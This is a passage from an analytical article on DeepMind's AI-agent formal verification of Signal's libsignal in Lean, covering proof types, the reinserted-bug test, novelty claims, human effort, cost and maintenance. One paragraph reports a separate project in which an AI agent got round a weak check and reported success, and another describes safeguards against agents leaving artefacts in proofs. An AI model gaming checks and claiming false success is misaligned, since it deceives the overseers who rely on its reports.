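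Even the stronger version may not cover a whole chat. Two phones can keep several sessions for the same chat and start new ones after an error, so one session can recover while a thief gets in through another. *From Specs to Apps* (Said and Morio, 2026) reproduced this known counterexample in its models of Signal and WhatsApp. Anyone reviewing DeepMind's specifications should therefore check whether the theorem covers one session or the whole chat.

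### Symbolic and computational proofs

The team used two kinds of security proof, which treat cryptography differently.

A symbolic proof assumes that the cryptography is perfect. Messages are expressions rather than strings of bits, and the attacker can do only what a fixed list of rules allows. Here is a toy version in Lean:

```lean
inductive Term where
  | text : Nat → Term
  | key  : Nat → Term
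  | enc  : Term → Term → Term

inductive Knows (seen : List Term) : Term → Prop where
  | saw (t : Term) (h : t ∈ seen) : Knows seen t
  | encrypt {m k : Term} :
      Knows seen m → Knows seen k → Knows seen (.enc m k)
  | decrypt {m k : Term} :
      Knows seen (.enc m k) → Knows seen k → Knows seen m

theorem leak :
    Knows [.enc (.text 7) (.key 1), .key 1] (.text 7) :=
  .decrypt (k := .key 1) (.saw _ (by simp)) (.saw _ (by simp))
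```

`enc m k` stands for message `m` encrypted with key `k`. The attacker knows everything on the list `seen`, can encrypt known messages with known keys, and can decrypt a message if she knows its key. In `leak`, she has seen both an encrypted message and its key, so she can learn the contents. A symbolic secrecy proof would show that if she had seen only the encrypted message, no sequence of these rules would give her the contents.

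The rules leave out anything an attacker might gain from the actual bits. Cheval and colleagues explain that an encrypted message in such a model reveals nothing about its contents, not even their length. Said and Morio cite research showing that models that omit certain unusual public keys can miss real attacks.

A computational proof works with actual bits, and the attacker can be any program with a realistic amount of computing time. These proofs usually involve a game. The attacker picks two messages of equal length, sees the encryption of one of them and guesses which it was. Guessing at random wins half the time, and the attacker's advantage is how much better than that she can do. A typical theorem has this form:

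```
advantage ≤ n × (a + b)
```

Here `n` is the number of sessions, `a` is the best chance of breaking the method for agreeing on keys, and `b` is the best chance of breaking the encryption. If there are a billion sessions (about 2^30) and `a + b` is 2^-100, the advantage is at most 2^-70, or about one in 10^21. This formula is a textbook form, and a bound for the whole Signal protocol would have more terms. The proof's assumptions about the underlying cryptography include that `a` and `b` are small.

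EconoTimes reports that the computational proofs cover PQXDH together with the Triple Ratchet, against classical attackers (those without a quantum computer). These proofs address message confidentiality and authenticity, forward secrecy and post-compromise security. A separate symbolic proof establishes handshake secrecy against an attacker who records a handshake today and gets a quantum computer later.

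Said and Morio note that PQXDH still relies on conventional cryptography for authentication, so an attacker who already has a large quantum computer during the handshake could impersonate someone. This is a limit of Signal's design, and no proof about the code can remove it.

Antipov is right to warn that the work does not fully prove post-quantum security. The reported quantum result is about the starting key, so it does not show that the spqr ratchet makes a conversation private again after a theft. The result is also symbolic, so it does not measure the attacker's chance of success.

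### Why this does not mean Signal has no bugs

Ganglani (2026), in *DeepMind AlphaProof Code*, disputes the popular view that Signal now has zero bugs. He says the proofs show that no bug in the library, known or unknown, breaks a particular set of security rules. That is nearly right, but the proofs cover one program built around the library and leave out parts of the library itself. A bug could also crash this program without contradicting any theorem, since a crashed program reveals no messages.

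The proofs don't cover group chats, the phone apps, key generation, the use of several devices, or side channels such as timing. That leaves out a lot of what people do with Signal. Group chats, which the team has left for future work, need extra mechanisms to give every member the right keys. Linked devices give attackers another way in, and Antipov mentions a known attack that connects an outsider's device to a protected chat without breaking any encryption.

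The theorems also assume that Alice and Bob start with each other's real identity keys. Symbolic Software (2026) analysed Signal with Verifpal, an automated tool for checking protocol designs, and found that all six properties it checked (confidentiality and authentication for each of three messages) failed when the attacker could replace both people's identity keys. Signal added an automatic key check in August 2026, but DeepMind's team did not verify how it works in the app.

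Software can have serious flaws outside its verified parts. In a public dispute with Cryspen, a company that verifies cryptographic software, Symbolic Software (2026) reported several vulnerabilities in Cryspen's libraries. Two of the most severe, including one that broke forward secrecy, were in hpke-rs, which one of Signal's components uses. This is one side's account, but it also says Cryspen's chief executive later merged the fixes.

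The theorems do not apply to WhatsApp either, although it uses the Signal protocol. Said and Morio found undocumented differences between libsignal and WhatsApp's modified version of it. Libnanews' *Signal* (2026) calls the work an important advance but not a guarantee on every device. The work does not show that the code has no bugs, but Signal's chief technology officer, Ehren Kret, says it gives the company "even greater confidence" in the code's privacy guarantees.

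### The two old bugs

The two bugs that DeepMind's team put back into the code were real ones from Signal's past, Newzroom dot Africa reports. According to Antipov, one caused the program to save an unsafe session state, and the other broke a check on a public key when someone reconnected. EconoTimes reports that the agents' proofs of insecurity showed that each bug violated one of the symbolic theorems.

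These descriptions resemble, and may well be of, two flaws that Cheval and colleagues found in libsignal and reported to Signal. Both flaws weakened forward secrecy. One could leave a copy of a private key in the phone's storage after the phone should have deleted it, so a thief who later got into the phone would have some of the inputs used to compute old starting keys. The other could make Bob's phone set up a second session with the same starting key as an earlier session, so keys stolen from the duplicate could expose messages from the original.

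Neither flaw let anyone read messages without also stealing keys from a phone. Signal's developers fixed each within about a week of receiving a proposed fix.

Cheval and colleagues found these flaws partly by hand. They used an automated analysis of a simplified model to look for possible flaws, then read the code to check whether they were real. DeepMind's agents proved their result directly about the compiled program, but people had already found the bugs the agents worked on.

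Some accounts understate the result of DeepMind's test. The WIRED article that Schneier quotes says the old versions "could not be formally verified". But an agent can fail to prove a program secure even if the program has no bug, because the agent missed an idea or ran out of time. A proof of insecurity removes this doubt by showing that an attack exists. In the toy example, the proof of `leak` is itself the attack, which uses the key to decrypt the encrypted text.

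The test is good evidence that the specifications place real requirements on the code. The bug in the saved session breaks a theorem only if the specification tracks what the program stores, and the bug in the key check breaks one only if the model includes public keys that a phone following the protocol would never send. Simplified models often leave out such details.

But two bugs are too few to estimate how many others the specifications would catch. Specifications that missed half of all serious bugs would still catch both of two randomly chosen ones a quarter of the time. DeepMind's team also didn't pick these two at random. And because both bugs violated symbolic theorems, the test is weaker evidence about the computational theorems.

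The test is also weak evidence that the agents could discover an unknown bug. Libsignal's code and change history are public, so a model could have seen the fixes during training. Even if it did, the proofs of insecurity would be no less valid.

A larger test could use many artificial bugs. Said and Morio ran a similar test on their own tool, which watches a running app and compares its cryptographic operations with a formal model. The tool detected malformed messages and misuse of cryptographic functions, but not an app that leaked secret keys by hiding them in ordinary chat messages. A similar list of what AlphaProof Code detects and misses would be more informative than two successes.

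The agents found no new vulnerability in the parts of Signal they verified. This is more reassuring than the same result from an ordinary audit, because auditors can miss things. If the trusted base is right, the completed proofs rule out every violation of the theorems in that program.

Antipov reports that the team found 15 gaps and errors in an earlier academic analysis of the Double Ratchet, none of them in Signal's code. Several analyses of the Double Ratchet rely on proofs written by hand, which Cheval and colleagues describe as very difficult to check.

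### The claim to be first

Chaudhuri and colleagues claim to be the first to link a protocol's security guarantees to unmodified code in wide use. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* attributes a broader claim to DeepMind, that nobody had formally verified the implementation of a widely deployed cryptographic protocol before, by any method.

The broader claim is hard to defend. *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* (Bhargavan, 2025) describes how Cryspen helped to formally analyse the design and implementation of Signal's post-quantum ratchet, which is only one component of a widely deployed protocol. CryptoBap, the framework in Nasrabadi's thesis, had also verified the machine code of protocol implementations, with test cases that included WireGuard, a popular VPN protocol.

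The narrower claim holds up better, because most earlier work lacks at least one of the things the claim mentions. Many studies of Signal, including the 2016 analysis by Cohn-Gordon and colleagues and the one by Cheval and colleagues, cover only its design. The Cheval analysis took experts several months, even with an automated tool.

Other researchers verified code they had written for the purpose. *SOTA Signal verif*, a set of notes on earlier efforts, lists Signal\*, a verified version of Signal's JavaScript library. Kobeissi and colleagues verified their own version in TypeScript, but it left out the part of the ratchet that makes a new key for each message. The miTLS project did similar work for TLS, the protocol that protects web connections. Researchers can design such code to be easy to verify, but the proofs help users only if an app adopts the code.

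Some projects verified existing code that was not a whole cryptographic protocol. Microsoft's SymCrypt work covers cryptographic algorithms, and PQShield's *Formally verifying AVX2 rejection sampling for ML-KEM* covers a single routine optimised for one type of processor. The seL4 proofs cover the implementation of the small core of an operating system.

Said and Morio connected their proofs to real apps by monitoring Signal Desktop and WhatsApp Web while the apps were running. This took only three person-weeks for WhatsApp Web, even though its code is not public. However, their guarantees apply only to the runs they observed, while AlphaProof Code's theorems cover every possible run. They also had to annotate Signal Desktop's libraries, so the code they monitored there was not strictly unmodified.

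CryptoBap is the most serious challenge to the narrower claim, since it also starts from machine code and ends with security properties. Whether it defeats that claim depends on how much of a protocol the proofs have to cover, and on whether extracting a model and passing it to other tools counts as connecting the guarantees to the code. AlphaProof Code has a clearer claim to be new in its scale, since it connects a whole compiled program to the privacy of a conversation whose keys keep changing.

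## How people and agents shared four weeks of work

The Signal verification took four weeks. Ferreira (2026), in *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, credits "human-bot cooperation" for the speed. Researchers and AI models did draft the specifications together, but the phrase fits the proofs less well, because Chaudhuri and colleagues describe the prover agents as autonomous.

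### Who did what

DeepMind's summary, which Schneier quotes, goes through the work in order. With the bug test added, the division of labour looks like this:

| Stage | What the AI did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications | Helped turn Signal's security goals into Lean | Guided the drafting and reviewed every specification |
| Proofs | Wrote about 6.5 million lines | Left the writing to the agents |
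| Audit | Marked places that needed a second look | Reviewed those places |
| Bug test | Proved both altered programs insecure | Put two old bugs back into the code |

According to Ganglani, the experts reviewed the specifications before the provers started. This order saves work because changing one definition can invalidate every proof that uses it. Verification teams usually still revise the specifications a little after proving begins, since a failed proof is often the first sign that a statement is wrong.

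Models helped to draft the specifications, so AI Founders' *DeepMind's Agents Wrote 6.5 Million Lines of Proof for Signal* (2026) goes too far in crediting humans with writing the 26,000 trusted lines.

AI Founders, citing another site's reading of the technical paper, reports that the framework replays every proof in a fresh environment so that nothing left over from an agent's session can affect the result. The framework also bans `sorry` and `native_decide`, a command that proves a statement by running compiled code that the kernel does not check.

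An audit is still useful after all this, because a valid proof can be worthless. Lean accepts the following theorem:

```lean
theorem always_1000 (n : Nat) (h₁ : n < 5) (h₂ : 10 < n) :
    n = 1000 := by
  omega
```

No number is both below 5 and above 10, so the theorem applies to nothing. An agent reading the file can notice that the assumptions contradict each other and point them out to a person. In a large project, the two assumptions might be hundreds of lines apart, so a tired reviewer could easily miss the contradiction.

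*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes mistakes that proof did not catch in a project where AI agents wrote and verified security software in the language Ada/SPARK. One program, an encoder for post-quantum cryptography, was correct for only one set of parameters. Another derived keys with parts in the wrong order and still passed every check. In a third case, an agent got round a weak check and reported success. The project's main lesson was that an agent can achieve only what it gets feedback on. Lean gives no feedback on whether a specification matches what people meant, so checking this is a sensible use of experts' time.

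A weakness of the audit is that the agents choose what the experts look at again, and a model may not flag a definition it misinterprets. The main protection against this is the earlier review of every specification, which did not depend on an agent flagging a problem first.

### Three figures for the length of the proofs

The blog post by Kohli and Chaudhuri gives two line counts, over three million and over six million. The technical write-up gives about 6.5 million, which is the figure to use because it is the most precise and agrees with the post's "over six million".

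The proof has 250 lines for every line that people have to trust. Over 28 days, that averages about 232,000 lines of proof a day, or 160 a minute around the clock. The pace must have been higher while the provers were running, because work on the specifications took up part of the four weeks. For comparison, the original proof of seL4, the verified operating-system core, had about 200,000 lines.

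These numbers are a poor measure of how hard the work was, because the agents had little reason to keep their proofs short. If better provers had proved the same theorems in one million lines, the daily figure would look less impressive, but the result would be easier to check.

### What the 1% refers to

DeepMind's post describes the parts that needed a second look as "just one percent of the codebase". News reports differ on what the 1% refers to. EconoTimes repeats the word "codebase", while *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* takes it to mean 1% of the proof. Newzroom dot Africa first calls it a share of the codebase, then writes that the agents ask humans to resolve about 1% of issues, which would be a share of problems rather than of code.

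The amount of code depends heavily on the reading:

| If "codebase" means | 1% of it is |
|---|---|
| The Lean proofs | 65,000 lines |
| The trusted specifications and processor semantics | 260 lines |
| The compiled program | 1,400 instructions |

The post's next sentence says that Lean automatically checks the rest, which suggests that the post is referring to the Lean proofs. That sentence would not be true of the trusted lines, because Lean cannot check whether the other 99% of them mean the right thing.

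65,000 lines is two and a half times the size of the whole trusted base. If five people had spent a full working week on it, each would have had to read 2,600 lines a day. They could have done that by reading the statements of lemmas and skipping the proofs, but it would not have been a close reading.

It is safest not to convert "about 1% of the codebase" into lines. The figure is also not the share of the material that people reviewed, because they had already gone through every specification. Schock (2026), on the German site SmartHome Kompass, writes that people rechecked only about 1% of the code, and a reader could easily conclude that nobody looked at the rest.

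### A team of five and a paper with nine authors

According to AI Founders, The Register reported a team of five, which makes at most 20 person-weeks over the four weeks. The write-up has nine authors, but both numbers can be right because research papers often list supervisors and advisers as authors. Even if all nine had worked full-time, the total would be 36 person-weeks, less than one person's working year.

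These people were unusually qualified, though. Jonathan Katz, one of the three authors from Google outside DeepMind, co-wrote a standard textbook on modern cryptography, and Tej Chajed specializes in proving systems software correct. A company without such experts should not expect to verify its own software in 20 person-weeks, even with the same agents.

According to Schock, DeepMind says such work used to take expert teams years. AI Founders compares the project's 20 person-weeks with the roughly 20 person-years spent on seL4, about 50 times as much, but notes that the two figures aren't directly comparable. WIRED reported that the four-week run built on earlier formal verification of Signal. The 20 person-weeks presumably also exclude the time DeepMind spent building AlphaProof Code and training Gemini.

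The seL4 figure of 20 person-years, by contrast, includes about nine that its developers attributed to reusable tools, libraries and methods, which leaves 11 for the proof itself. That is still nearly 30 times as much work as 20 person-weeks. If all nine authors worked full-time, it would be about 16 times as much.

*The Prover Is the Judge* reports that the effort needed for its kind of verification fell by a factor of roughly 20 to 40. The projects' figures are similar partly by coincidence, since the projects proved different things and measured effort differently. But together the figures make it unlikely that the saving in human work is small.

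Other projects from 2026 also finished within weeks. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how parallel coding agents moved CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness, into Lean in six weeks. Those agents had an advantage over DeepMind's because they could follow CompCert's existing, complete proof in another proof assistant.

In *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage*, Traytel (2026) left more of the work to AI. He asked Claude to use the proof assistant Isabelle to formalise a recent theorem in financial mathematics, a subject in which he calls himself "quite clueless". Claude Fable 5 worked until it reached the limits of his subscription, then Claude Opus 5 continued from its notes and plans. Traytel mostly encouraged the models to keep going and occasionally suggested that they look for existing definitions. After three weeks he had a finished proof of over 100,000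 lines.

Traytel could stay this detached because mathematicians had already written down the theorem and a proof, but DeepMind's team had to work out what the theorems about Signal should be. More capable provers would not remove that job, so the human work in a project like this may shrink more slowly than the total work.

### Signal's part and Signal's response

Schock reports that Signal's staff gave feedback on the methodology. This helps because the people who maintain libsignal know what it is meant to do, for example which keys a phone should have deleted by the end of a handshake. But this feedback is not an independent review of the 18,000 lines of specifications and definitions, and it does not mean that Signal has certified them.

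Ehren Kret, Signal's chief technology officer, called the translation of live code into valid Lean theorems "a major breakthrough", according to AI Founders. Kret is well placed to judge whether the result is useful to Signal, but comments that accompany a company's announcement are nearly always favourable. His praise is also for the method as much as for the finding about Signal.

The WIRED article calls the work "further independent validation" of the cryptography. It is independent in the sense that Signal did not do it, but Google still has an interest in the result, because its Google Messages app uses the Signal protocol and the project advertises Google's AI agents. So it matters more that outsiders can check the published proofs.

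Ganglani reports that the discussion on Hacker News, a popular forum for software developers, drew 182 comments in about 18 hours. The sharpest comments were about the gap between what the proofs cover and what the publicity implied.

### What the computing may have cost

*DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* reports that Google told WIRED the approach is computationally demanding. AI Founders adds that Google declined to say how much the computing cost.

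Writing out the finished text was probably a small part of the cost. At about 15 tokens a line, 6.5 million lines come to roughly 100 million tokens. If we assume a price of $20 per million tokens, writing them out once would cost about $2,000. Reasoning, failed attempts, rereading files and running Lean after each change would cost more. Google calls the method demanding, so these must have multiplied the cost many times over.

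Whether verification has become cheap depends on the missing computing cost. If an expert costs $10,000 a week, the 20 person-weeks come to $200,000, and the 11 person-years of the seL4 proof to about $5.7 million. If the computing cost a few hundred thousand dollars, the agents saved a lot of money. If it cost several million, they mainly saved time. That would still be very valuable to someone who needs an answer this month, but most software projects could not afford the computing.

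Computing also tends to get cheaper, unlike experts' time, so a method that is too expensive for ordinary software in 2026 may be affordable a few years later even if the agents don't improve.

### Larger programs

Chaudhuri and colleagues write that their results suggest AI can make formal verification practical for real-world systems. Chaudhuri was more cautious in WIRED, saying there is "a long distance to go" before the method can scale to all the world's software. Both statements can be true, because libsignal is a real-world system but is small and unusually well studied.

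The verified program is about 560 kilobytes. A 50-megabyte program is about 90 times as large, so at the same rate its proof would run to 580 million lines and take the same agents and computers nearly seven years. This estimate is rough because large programs contain repeated code, which lets agents reuse lemmas, but their parts also interact in more ways. More computers would reduce the time, though checking such a proof would also be difficult.

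The amount of human time needed depends mainly on how much people want to guarantee, so a huge program with one simple safety property could need less expert review than Signal did. A program with hundreds of features is harder, because each feature needs its own definition of correct behaviour.

Readers of Schneier's blog disagreed about how hard this will be. dsanford0 thought that many programs are fairly simple finite-state machines, which move between a limited number of situations, and should be easy to verify. Rontea expected full applications and large codebases to be the real challenge. Both have a point, since the controller of a medical pump is a much better candidate for verification than a web browser. Newzroom dot Africa mentions medical devices and power grids among the possible uses.

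DeepMind also wants to combine verification with CodeMender, its AI tool for repairing security flaws, according to Newzroom dot Africa. One agent could then fix a bug while others prove that the fixed version meets the specification. Wider use still depends on computing power and on better tools and workflows.

### What happens when libsignal changes

The theorems about libsignal 0.105.4 will stay true, but they will gradually stop describing the code people use. Signal has tended to release a new version every two or three weeks. If each version needed another four-week project, the proofs would always be out of date.

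Updating the proofs should take much less time than writing them. Someone compiles the new version, puts the resulting bytes into Lean, and reruns the old proofs to see which ones fail. The repair depends on the change. For example, the nine-instruction `reduce` function overwrites registers `x1`, `x2` and `x3`. If a new compiler uses `x4` in place of `x2`, the function still gives the right remainder, but the theorem that it leaves all other registers unchanged becomes false. An agent then only has to correct the list of registers in that theorem and wherever other proofs rely on it.

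If Signal's developers calculate the remainder in a new way, the agent has to write a new proof for that function, but the functions that call it can still use the same contract. A change to the protocol itself, such as an extra key in the handshake, takes more work because the specifications may have to change, and the experts would then have to review them again.

Many updates probably won't touch the protocol. AI Founders lists five parts of libsignal outside the verified components: zkgroup, attest, account-keys, usernames and media. For example, a change to how Signal handles usernames doesn't change the source code of the handshake and ratchet. DeepMind's program might then compile to nearly the same file as before, and most of the old proofs could carry over.

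Signal could not responsibly hold back an urgent security fix for weeks while agents repaired proofs, so it would have to release the fix first and verify it afterwards. In the meantime, a broken proof could mean either that the new code has a bug or that the agents haven't finished. The agents could determine which by completing the proof or by proving the new version insecure, as they did with the two old bugs.

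Signal is a nonprofit, so it would probably need continued help from Google, or cheaper provers, to keep the proofs current. Verifying the next ten libsignal releases and publishing the hours and computing costs would be better evidence that the method is practical than another large proof of a single version.
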